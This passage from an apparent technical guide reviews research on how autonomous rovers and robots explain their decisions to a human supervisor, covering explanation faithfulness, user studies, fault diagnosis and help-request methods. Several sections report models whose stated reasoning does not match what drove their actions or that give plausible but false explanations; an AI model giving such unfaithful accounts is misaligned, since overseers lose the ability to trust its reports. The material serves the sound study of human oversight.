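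A stand-in model explains the controller only to the extent that their decisions match, and a high overall match can hide errors in dangerous situations. Suppose engineers record 10,000 decisions, of which 100 were made close to a drum. A stand-in that differs from the controller in all 100 and matches it in the rest still agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. The site should ask the engineers to report agreement in dangerous situations separately, using data they didn't use to fit the stand-in.

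Even if the stand-in matched the controller perfectly on the recorded data, that wouldn't prove that the two make decisions in the same way. Bellot and colleagues showed that the same past behaviour can fit different internal models that lead to opposite choices later. Engineers can learn more by experimenting with the controller itself. If the stand-in's rule suggests that the rover slowed down because of a rack, they can remove the rack in a simulation and see whether the rover still slows down.

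Other controllers produce an explanation in words. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models write a description of the scene and a plan before they act. A supervisor can then read the stated reason for a turn before the robot makes it, but this may not be the real reason, because the network can produce a convincing text that doesn't determine the movement.

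### A plausible reason and the real one

A faithful explanation reports what actually led to the action, but people can be just as satisfied with one that is merely plausible. According to the 2020 survey, a system that learns which explanations users find satisfying may end up giving false ones.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) also distinguish reasoning text that improves a robot's performance from text that reflects how the robot chose its action. They studied a driving model, Alpamayo, before and after further training that rewarded accurate driving. For 200 examples, an annotator compared the two versions' texts and judged whether each text fitted the scene.

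The steering improved most reliably when the new text was better than the old one. But it also improved in cases where the old text was better, or where the two were similar and neither fitted the scene. Better text was therefore only weakly linked to better driving. The study's 200 examples, split among several categories, are too few to measure the link precisely, but they are good reason not to assume that a robot that drives better also explains itself better.

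Foutter and colleagues call a driving model strictly faithful if its actions follow its text even when someone changes that text. If a person replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera picture must not be able to restore the original action by another route. Because this is hard to test at scale, they trained a second model to look for contradictions between the scene, the steps of the text and the movement, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. This raised their faithfulness score by 4 per cent over one existing training method and by 18 per cent over another.

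The score measures consistency, which Foutter and colleagues point out is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The network might choose the movement in some other way and then produce a text that fits it perfectly. Somewhat better evidence comes from artificial images of rare situations, where the retrained model responded to changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. But this evidence also comes from driving, where training data are far more plentiful than in a waste store.

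Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that a robot arm can also write the correct plan and then fail to follow it. For example, the text says the robot will pick up the soup, but the arm takes the cream cheese. On familiar simulated tasks, the text was right every time, and most failures came from the movements. A supervisor who read only the text would have thought everything was going well.

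One remedy is to check possible movements before the robot acts. The system generates several, simulates each, and has another vision-language model choose the one that best matches what the robot has announced. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks, and by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. The check makes the robot more likely to do what it has announced, but doesn't show that the announced reason is the real one. It also needs an accurate simulator, which is harder to provide for a cluttered aisle than for a virtual table.

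The reasoning text does influence what these robots do somewhat. In a simulation reported in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), giving correct reasoning text to a robot with a faulty instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's written reasoning influences its movement by making the robot act after only some of its reasoning steps. If the movement differs greatly from the one it makes after all the steps, the missing steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning, which suggests that it could often have moved in much the same way without the text. According to the paper, this is likely because the underlying model originally learned to act without reasoning. The influence of the text therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

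Engineers can use three checks on a learned planner's explanations before they let it into the store:

| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with the sensor data | The stated reason was present | The rover may have acted for another reason |
| Compare the text with the movement | The rover did what it announced | The reason may be invented |
| Remove the stated reason in a simulation and run it again | If the action changes, the reason mattered in that case | The real store may differ from the simulation |

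A failure on the last check is ambiguous. Suppose a rover reports that it stopped because of a fallen bracket, but it still stops after the engineers remove the bracket. The explanation may be false, or there may have been a second obstacle behind the bracket, with either one enough to stop the rover. The engineers have to remove both obstacles before they can tell which.

A BDI agent's record shows which belief triggered which plan, so an explanation based on it is faithful as long as the record is accurate. But the record goes back only as far as the belief. If a neural network supplied the belief "there is an obstacle", the agent can't explain why the network detected one. If a language model rewrites the record as friendly sentences, it may add a reason that the record doesn't contain.

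The supervisor can't run any of these simulations while a rover is waiting for her, so the display should mark which answers come directly from the decision record and which a language model generated. It should also show the camera picture and sensor readings next to both.

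## Testing whether explanations help the supervisor

A rover can give the real reason for stopping without helping the supervisor. She may not have time to read it, may misunderstand it, or may find it so convincing that she stops checking the camera picture. Engineers can't discover these problems by inspecting the rover, so they have to test its explanations on people and decide beforehand what would count as an improvement.

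### What counts as help

An explanation helps if the supervisor predicts the rover's behavior better, steps in at better moments, or relies on the rover more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Measuring satisfaction and trust isn't enough, because people can be just as satisfied with a false reason, and more trust is harmful if the rover isn't reliable enough to justify it.

Even the number of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose the rovers make 100 proposals that need the supervisor's consent, and 90 of them are good. An explanation changes her decisions like this:

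| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 79 | 90 |

With the explanation, the supervisor makes 11 more correct decisions and would probably report more trust, but she also accepts twice as many bad proposals. The explanation prevents 14 wrong refusals and causes 3 wrong acceptances, so it is worth having only if a wrong acceptance is less than about 4.7 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. In the waste store, a wrong refusal delays a reading, whereas a wrong acceptance may puncture a drum, so the site should reject this explanation.

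### Several short reasons or one detailed reason

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) compared styles of explanation for autonomous underwater vehicles. Their chat system, MIRIAM, runs beside a commercial mission display and lets operators type questions about what a vehicle is doing. Underwater links are limited and unreliable, so the system often has to answer from incomplete data.

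To build the explanations, the researchers had an expert watch recorded missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud. They turned this commentary into a decision tree, with general reasons at the top and details further down. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up, the software compares the tree with the mission so far to find possible reasons. It labels its confidence in each as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80 per cent) or low. Fixed templates turn the result into sentences, because customers in the military and the energy industry prefer wording that doesn't vary.

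This method works for any vehicle, even one with a neural network controller, because it uses the expert's account instead of the vehicle's own record. But it can't guarantee that an answer is faithful, because the chat system will repeat any mistakes in that account.

The participants were 21 specialists in software for underwater vehicles, in three groups of seven. All the groups watched the same three recorded missions, but each group saw a different style of explanation in the chat window. After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding.

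| Style | Example of an answer | How the vehicles work | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix to improve the survey data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | It is taking a GPS fix to improve the survey data | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several short reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 5.57 | 6.14 |

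Explanations that gave several short reasons scored significantly higher than either of the other styles on both questions. Giving only one reason caused trouble when the most likely reason changed during a mission. To people who had seen a single reason, the system seemed to switch explanations, while the others had seen both possibilities from the start. By the third mission, however, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

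These ratings record how much people felt they understood, but nobody had to predict what a vehicle would do next or find a fault. Before they began, the participants had also rated their knowledge of such vehicles above 6 out of 7, so they may not have needed the details. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of song recommendations, in which people without special training did best with detailed and complete explanations. A new rover supervisor may be more like the people in that earlier study.

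The differences are also less certain than the statistics suggest. The reported test value for the combined understanding score is 17.8, which with 21 people would mean that the three groups' scores hardly overlapped. But the group averages were 5.3, 5.0 and 5.9, and individual scores typically varied by a point or more around them. The analysis probably counted each person's ratings of the three missions as coming from different people.

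### Reading while two things happen

Longer explanations may do more harm when several robots report at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this with simulated search drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Their display shows explanations unprompted, because people on an emergency mission may have no time to ask for them.

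The researchers first showed recorded missions to 26 students who were familiar with drones, and 83 per cent couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. They then added a short message next to the drone's symbol on the map that described the event and the drone's response, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower. A larger box with video frames and further details appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

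Seventy-eight people with no drone experience, recruited online, tested the new design by watching one of five missions each. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The missions lasted about 90 seconds, and the video stopped after an explanation from a drone so that participants could describe what was going on.

In two of the missions, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. Among the online participants, 64 per cent of those given short statements were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent of those given detailed explanations. If each mission had about the same number of viewers, roughly 16, this is a difference of two or three people. That would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the underwater study. The median workload scores were almost the same, at 86 with short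 statements and 84.5 with detailed explanations, so a workload questionnaire wouldn't have revealed the difference in awareness.

Participants correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there had been. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore suggest limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. Four is close to the limit Cowan found for short-term memory. But the rover supervisor also has to remember what the other rovers are doing, so four may be too many for her.

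### Trading understanding against workload

An explanation that leaves things out is easier to take in but less informative. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) describe this trade-off mathematically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They note that explanations and similar information reduced workload in some earlier experiments, increased it in others, and hardly changed it in others still.

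The information-bottleneck method looks for the simplified description Z that makes this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X is the full set of facts, Y is what the person wants to predict, and Z is the description. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits of information the description gives about Y, and I(X;Z) is the number of bits it keeps about the original facts. The best description is the one most useful for prediction after subtracting a penalty for its complexity. The number β sets the penalty per bit, so a busy supervisor needs a higher β.

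Suppose a rover at a blocked aisle either takes a detour or waits, and its choice depends on its charge and the time of day. The four situations are equally common:

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| High charge | Detour 100% of the time | Detour 90% of the time |
| Low charge | Detour 10% of the time | Detour 0% of the time |

An explanation that covers all four situations keeps 2 bits about the facts and gives 0.77 bits about the rover's choice. The short version, "it takes the detour if its charge is high", keeps 1 bit and gives 0.71. Including the time of day therefore doubles the complexity but adds only about 0.05 bits of information about the choice. If β is 0.1, the short version scores 0.61 and the full one 0.57. If β is 0.02, the full version scores higher, and if β is 0.8, giving no explanation scores higher than either.

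Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities are related to people's workload and understanding. Participants saw simplified descriptions of what a simulated agent was trying to achieve, in one task about moving through a grid and another about collecting coloured samples. More complex descriptions were associated with higher NASA-TLX workload ratings. In both tasks, descriptions that lost more information were associated with poorer understanding of which features mattered to the agent. A measure of understanding based on the agent's behaviour showed the same pattern only in the grid task. The colour task used more complicated pictures, and the researchers warn that even a good simplification must be displayed well.

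The formula can help engineers shortlist explanations, but they shouldn't use it to choose one for the store, because it gives little weight to rare situations, however dangerous. If the rover drives too close to a drum once in a thousand rounds, an explanation that omits this loses almost no information on average. The engineers have to mark such cases as facts that every explanation must include.

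Contrastive explanations shorten answers by dropping the reasons that apply to both the action taken and the alternative. Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision trees and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation contained more than about ten reasons. But a short answer is useful only if it contrasts the rover's action with the alternative the supervisor had in mind.

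### Catching the robot's mistakes

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model for deciding what a machine should disclose. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the machine shows its goal and what is happening. At the second, it shows its reasoning, and at the third, its predictions and how uncertain they are. A rover could report that it is going to aisle 4, that it chose this route because aisle 2 is wet, and that it should arrive in two minutes unless staff have blocked the way.

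Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the second level in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Sixty people, mostly in their early twenties, supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering questions. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, six of them bad. People could find the bad ones by checking them against a commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard was still there.

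One group of 20 saw only the suggestions. Another also saw the reason for each, and the last saw the reason and how many hours old the information was.

| Average result | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions refused, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
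| Usability, from 8 to 56 | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

People who saw the reasons accepted about a third as many bad suggestions as people who saw none, and they didn't refuse significantly more good ones. This is probably because a reason gave them something to check. If RoboLeader's stated reason is to avoid fog and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the suggestion is obviously out of date.

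The group that made the fewest mistakes also gave the lowest ratings for trust and usability, so a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have rejected the version that worked best. The group's trust rating was significantly lower than that of the group shown the age of the information, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons.

Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. A report that is four hours old may or may not still be true, and Wright and colleagues believe this ambiguity encouraged complacency. Decision times were about the same in all three groups, so they don't show whether complacency was the cause. People may instead have thought hard about a report's age and drawn the wrong conclusion. Either way, the site should be careful about showing a number that the supervisor has no rule for using. A display could mark a radiation reading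 "too old to rely on" instead of giving its age in minutes.

A second experiment also gave people information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again appeared to encourage complacency. People plausibly gain less from hearing the agent's reasons when they can see more of the relevant facts themselves.

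Joseph Mercado and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2016 with people who chose between an agent's plans for several unmanned vehicles. Participants performed better as the agent disclosed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload didn't rise. In both experiments, however, the agent was wrong in about a third of cases or more. A supervisor has much less reason to keep checking a rover that is wrong once in a hundred proposals.

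In one mission of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. The online participants got only 23 per cent of the questions about that mission right, compared with 62.5 per cent for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted that a person was there. The researchers concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, but they had no missions without explanations for comparison. Participants also complained far more about unrecognisable objects in the video of the false sighting, so that video may have been hard to judge with or without an explanation.

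### When no explanation did as well

Winikoff gave one group of participants full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third no explanations. The participants, recruited online, read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. 104 participants remained in the analysis.

People trusted the robots more after contrastive explanations than after full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the robot had done the right thing than people who got none.

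Preferences were just as mixed. People preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one situation, the contrastive answer compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

Winikoff considered the robots trustworthy, so the study treats more trust as a good result. On that assumption, lower confidence after a full explanation is a bad sign, but if a rover were faulty, the same reaction could prevent an accident. The study measured only opinions, so it can't show whether any of the explanations would help a supervisor notice a mistake.

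Reviews of the wider research also disagree. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments in safety-critical work in 2022 and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined studies of people making decisions with AI in many fields and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as an explanation. Verhagen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), distinguishes transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it). A display of a rover's planned route is transparent but doesn't explain why the rover chose it.

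In simulations, Verhagen found that the effects of both depended on how much the person and the machine relied on each other for the task. An explanation that works for patrols may therefore not work when a rover and a supervisor handle a drum together. Verhagen's thesis also reports that people took on more moral responsibility for a decision when an agent explained its possible consequences. That is valuable in a supervisor who has to answer for the rovers, but it doesn't ensure good decisions.

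### A predictable robot instead

If explanations have such mixed effects, it may be better to build a robot that needs fewer of them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued that people need machines whose behaviour they can predict and control. In the store, this would mean giving the rovers a few simple rules and using the training time for practice.

Several findings support this view. In the tunnel simulation by Jiang and colleagues, experienced users chose better waypoints than novices, although the robot didn't explain itself to either group. The Idaho operators also worked better with a robot they could predict. Verhagen found the first signs that acting together with a machine helps people match their trust to what it can do. Practice also takes no attention during an emergency, whereas an explanation takes up attention when the supervisor has least to spare.

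But supervisors learn from practice mainly about what happens often. Rover 3 stopped at its junction because four conditions held at once. If each holds one time in ten, independently of the others, all four coincide on one visit in 10,000. A supervisor could work for years without seeing it. Even CSIRO's experienced operators couldn't always tell what their robots were trying to do. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, all the groups had the same training, and the group that was given reasons accepted far fewer bad suggestions than the group that wasn't.

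Simple rules make the rovers easier to predict, but they can also leave the supervisor less time for each one. Suppose the rovers stop and ask at every blocked aisle instead of choosing a detour, and this shortens the average patrol from 9 minutes to 6. In the queueing model, a supervisor with six rovers is then busy 74 per cent of the time instead of 56, and the average wait rises from 43 seconds to 70.

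Wright, Winikoff, Chiyah Garcia and their colleagues varied what people read and kept the machine's behaviour the same, so their studies can't show whether predictability would have helped more. The objection seems right about routine behaviour, which a supervisor should be able to predict without reading anything. Explanations are more useful for rare stops and for proposals that she can check against other information. To compare the two remedies, a site can give half of its new supervisors an extra hour of practice and the others an hour of training in using the explanations, then test both groups on faults that neither has seen.

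### A test in which the robot is sometimes wrong

Suppose the site has six supervisors and wants to know whether to add explanations to its display. In a simulator, each supervisor judges 20 good and 10 bad proposals with the explanations and a similar set without them. Three supervisors start with the explanations and three without, so that practice doesn't favour either display. During the test they also supervise the usual number of rovers and answer radio calls, because an explanation that helps in a quiet room may go unread during a shift.

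The cases should include true explanations, false ones and missing ones:

| What is happening | What the rover reports | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle 2 is wet, so aisle 4 is faster | Aisle 2 is wet | Accept the detour |
| The rover turns back in an empty aisle to let rover 5 out | It is making room for rover 5 | Leave it alone |
| Dust on the scanner looks like an obstacle | There is an obstacle ahead | Check the picture and refuse the detour |
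| A wheel has jammed | It is waiting for rover 5, which is nowhere near | Treat it as a fault |
| The rover asks to enter the high-radiation area, but its reason never arrives | Nothing | Withhold consent and ask why |

The dusty-scanner case is especially important because a supervisor who has learned only that the rover reports its real reasons will accept the detour.

For each display, an observer separately counts the bad proposals the supervisor accepts and the good ones she refuses. The observer also records how long each decision takes, how many healthy rovers she interrupts, and how long a faulty one continues before she gives a useful command. After some of the cases, the simulation pauses and she predicts what the rover will do next. She answers questions about trust and satisfaction last, and the site uses her answers only to find out why a display failed.

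The test should compare each supervisor's results with and without explanations. If the explanations made no difference, each supervisor would be equally likely to accept more or fewer bad proposals with them, ignoring ties. All six would then improve by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. At least five would improve by chance 11 per cent of the time, which is too often for that result to be reliable. Treating all 60 bad proposals as independent would overstate the evidence.

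A test in which a third of the proposals are bad also makes people suspicious, so the site needs a longer session at the rovers' normal error rate, with one bad proposal near the end. Even if all six supervisors catch it, the true miss rate for such errors could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The site should therefore repeat the session with new faults over the following months.

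Before the test, the person in charge decides how many more good proposals the store can tolerate supervisors refusing in order to catch more bad ones. If supervisors accept more bad proposals when they see explanations, the site should leave the explanations off the consent screen, even if supervisors like them. The explanations may still be useful after the shift, when there is time to check them against the rover's record.

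## Letting a machine draw inferences for the supervisor

An explanation gives the supervisor reasons and leaves her to draw the conclusion. She may not have time to do that when several rovers need attention at once, or there may be too many reasons to combine. Software can draw the conclusion for her and report, for example, that rover 2 has a jammed wheel. But she then relies on the software as well as the rover, and the software can also be wrong.

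### Finding and diagnosing faults

Fault-detection software predicts what a healthy robot would do and compares this with what it observes. A rover told to drive at 0.5 metres per second should cover 5 metres in ten seconds. If it has covered only 0.2 metres, the difference is 4.8 metres. The software raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. The limit has to allow for ordinary wheel slip, so a slowly failing motor may go unnoticed for a while.

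The comparison can also cover whole behaviours. *Explanation Capabilities for Behavior-Based Robot Control*, a NASA JPL brief in Tech Briefs (2012), proposed matching an autonomous vehicle's actions to sequences of known behaviours, such as a boat's response to another boat approaching head-on. The brief cites a study in which operators lacked information about the vehicle's situation, misjudged the data it sent back and gave it wrong commands. They made more errors as the vehicles became more autonomous. The brief reports no tests of the proposed software.

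A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each possible cause according to how likely that cause makes the evidence. Suppose rover 2 has halted in the middle of an aisle. In the site's records, 60 per cent of such halts came from a real obstacle, 30 per cent from dust on the laser scanner and 10 per cent from a jammed wheel. The wheel motor is now drawing a high current, and the camera shows a clear floor.

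| Cause | Probability before | Chance of high current | Chance of clear picture | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0030 | 3% |
| Dust on scanner | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0135 | 14% |
| Jammed wheel | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0810 | 83% |

The software multiplies the numbers in each row and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.0975. The jammed wheel goes from the least likely cause to the most likely one.

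This calculation assumes that the list of causes is complete and that, for any given cause, the two readings don't affect each other. If a brake has locked and nobody put brakes on the list, the three probabilities still add up to 100 per cent. A very small total in the product column is a partial warning, because none of the listed causes then predicts the readings well.

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured how much different sensors reveal about the cause of a robot's failure. They made a simulated robot arm drop objects by weakening its grip, making the objects heavier or reducing friction. A small program trained on the arm's force and gripper readings identified the right cause 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the best method using camera pictures and 34.7 per cent for always guessing the most common cause. Pictures were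 much more useful when the arm couldn't find its object, because an obstruction or dim light is visible. Part of this contrast comes from the simulator, which doesn't show grip force or friction in its pictures, but the result is still a good reason to send motor currents to the control room as well as pictures.

A high score can also be misleading. A program that diagnosed failures to put an object into a container was right 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 60.5 per cent of the time when the camera angle was new. One of the causes of failure moved the container, and the program had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture. Before buying a diagnosis system, a site should ask for results from conditions that weren't in the training data.

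Pathak and Krishna also tried six open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. None diagnosed dropped objects from pictures better than always guessing the most common cause would. One model refused to diagnose any of the drops when "cannot be determined" was last in the list of answers, but almost never refused when that option came first. When they supplied the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models scored between 46 and 54 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for guessing the most common cause. With about 35 test cases, that is only two to five more correct answers. Larger models might do better, but the small program's results show that the readings contained nearly everything needed for the diagnosis.

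### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can make few errors and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because faults are rare. Suppose there is a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99 per cent of faults but also flags 2 per cent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks this gives:

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 99 |
| Healthy | 99,900 | 1,998 |

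Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 5 per cent. If the software checks each of the six rovers once a minute, the supervisor gets about seven false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every three hours. If each false alarm takes her a minute, they take up 12 per cent of her time. She will also learn that most alarms are false, and may be slow to respond to a real one.

A less sensitive detector might flag only 0.1 per cent of healthy checks but catch 90 per cent of faults. Nearly half of its alarms would be real, but it would miss ten times as many faults. Requiring two alarms in a row would make 71 per cent of alarms real and still catch 98 per cent of faults, if the errors were independent. But dust that causes a scanner error will probably cause the same error a minute later, so the second check should use a different sensor. The rover can often do this check by itself before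 the software alerts the supervisor.

### Choosing which robot to look at next

When several rovers need help, the supervisor should start with the one that gains most per minute of her time, which isn't always the most urgent. Suppose rover 1 misses one reading a minute while stuck and takes 1 minute to free, while rover 5 misses three readings a minute and takes 6 minutes. If she starts with rover 5, the two miss 3 × 6 + 1 × 7 = 25 readings. If she starts with rover 1, they miss 1 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 22. Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but it needs an estimate of how long each job will take her.

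Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tested a much more detailed version. Their model has four parts:

- how a robot's condition changes while the person is working with it
- how it changes while the person is busy elsewhere
- how long the person takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the person chooses in each situation

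The researchers measured all four by watching people work. They then kept the first three fixed, varied the fourth and simulated the mission to see which choices gave the best score. To limit the search, they used a single order of priority for each minute of an eight-minute mission, such as helping robots that needed a new route before robots that needed a new destination. With 24 possible orders per minute, there were still about 110 billion combinations, so a program searched by repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones it had found.

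In the simulated mission, robots fetched objects from a building whose layout was unknown at the start. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. In a first study with 16 people, participants collected the most objects with about six robots, but losses kept rising as the team grew. Participants with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three people did. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed its priorities.

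Twelve other people then supervised eight robots in three ways:

| Mode | Who chose the next robot | Choices that matched the model's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person | About 50% |
| Guided | The person, with suggested robots highlighted | About 60% |
| Automatic | The software, when the person pressed "Next" | Over 95% |

The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were slightly lower in the automatic mode than in the other two, although the differences weren't statistically significant. When the software chose the robot, people took 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction than in the manual mode, apparently because they first had to work out the robot's situation, whereas someone who chooses a robot has usually just looked at why it needs help.

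A minor computer upgrade had also made the predictions inaccurate. It made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search task from 20 seconds to 15. Once Crandall and colleagues put the new search times and the longer interactions into the model, its predictions matched the results. But nobody could have entered the longer interactions beforehand, because using the software caused them.

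People rated their workload lowest in the automatic mode, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't go to the robot they wanted. Eight preferred the guided mode. Several said it drew their attention to robots they might have missed, even though they often ignored its suggestions.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide attention instead of dictating it, since any such model will eventually fail. They tested only twelve people in one simulator, which is weak support for such a general claim. They also seem to have analyzed the 36 missions as if 36 different people had carried them out, which makes a real difference between the modes harder to detect. Guidance is still the safer choice for the store, because the supervisor can ignore a bad suggestion. The display should show what the suggested rover was doing and why it needs her,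 to save her the extra seconds.

### Asking only when the right action is unclear

A rover can also direct the supervisor's attention by sending a help request. Most people in the tunnel simulation described earlier liked being asked, but a rover that asks about everything is no better than one the supervisor has to drive. It should ask only when it is likely to choose wrongly, so it needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

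*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) measures a language model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's unreliable confidence into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the model lists up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo then drops the improbable options. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

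The cut-off comes from past situations in which engineers know the right action. Suppose they have 19 of these and want the right action to stay in the set at least 90 per cent of the time:

1. For each situation, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the right action from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
2. They sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
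3. They take the score at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Say it is 0.8.
4. In a new situation, the rover keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

With N examples and an accepted error rate of ε, the position is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall into any of 20 places in the ranking. It falls into one of the first 18 places 90% of the time, and the right action is then in the set. This works even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets then become larger and the robot asks more often.

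Suppose a rover at a blocked aisle assigns a probability of 55 per cent to waiting, 30 to a detour, 10 to turning back and 5 to something else. Waiting and the detour both pass the cut-off, so the rover asks the supervisor. If it assigns 85 per cent to waiting, only waiting passes, and the rover waits without asking.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples, which took one and a half to four hours to label. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent without help, but it asked for help in 92 per cent of the trials. With a simpler method of choosing the set, tuned to make equally good plans, the arm asked for help in every trial.

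In a kitchen test with a target of 85 per cent, the plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the system has described the scene correctly, and that the person gives the right answer.

The guarantee also lapses if conditions change, for example if a pipe leaks and wets the floor in a way that none of the examples covered. It applies only to the average over all decisions, and an average can hide errors near drums, as it can with stand-in models. The engineers should therefore calibrate decisions near drums separately and keep the enforced limits whatever the calibration shows.

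### Newer ways to decide when to ask

KnowNo chose among written plans. Later researchers applied the idea to models that control a robot's movements, as in *INSIGHT* (2025), which is about generating help requests in vision-language-action models. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), some later work also separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. The supervisor needs this distinction because she can clarify an ambiguous instruction in one sentence, but may have to take the joystick if a movement is too difficult for the robot.

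*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) built that distinction into a system for a real robot arm. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above", and a cut-off set by conformal prediction determines which options remain. If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the system asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the system asks the person to guide the arm by hand and later learns from the correction.

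When the arm placed cups in bins, people had to intervene in 6 per cent of the steps if the system requested help, compared with 10 per cent if they decided for themselves when to step in. When it inserted a block into a hole, the rates were almost the same, at 5 and 6 per cent. But these rates leave out the time people spent watching. Someone who decides when to step in has to watch every movement, while someone who waits for a request can attend to other robots. That saving could be worth much more to a supervisor of six rovers, provided the requests are reliable. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 examples of a few indoor tasks, so their results don't show that its requests would be reliable in a waste store.

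Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate their system on whether the whole task succeeds. It predicts how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's, and requests help if the difference is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they test many candidates on practice tasks, keep those that meet the target success rate with statistical confidence, and pick the one that requests help least often. In simulation, the system met its target in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9 per cent instead of 80 in the other.

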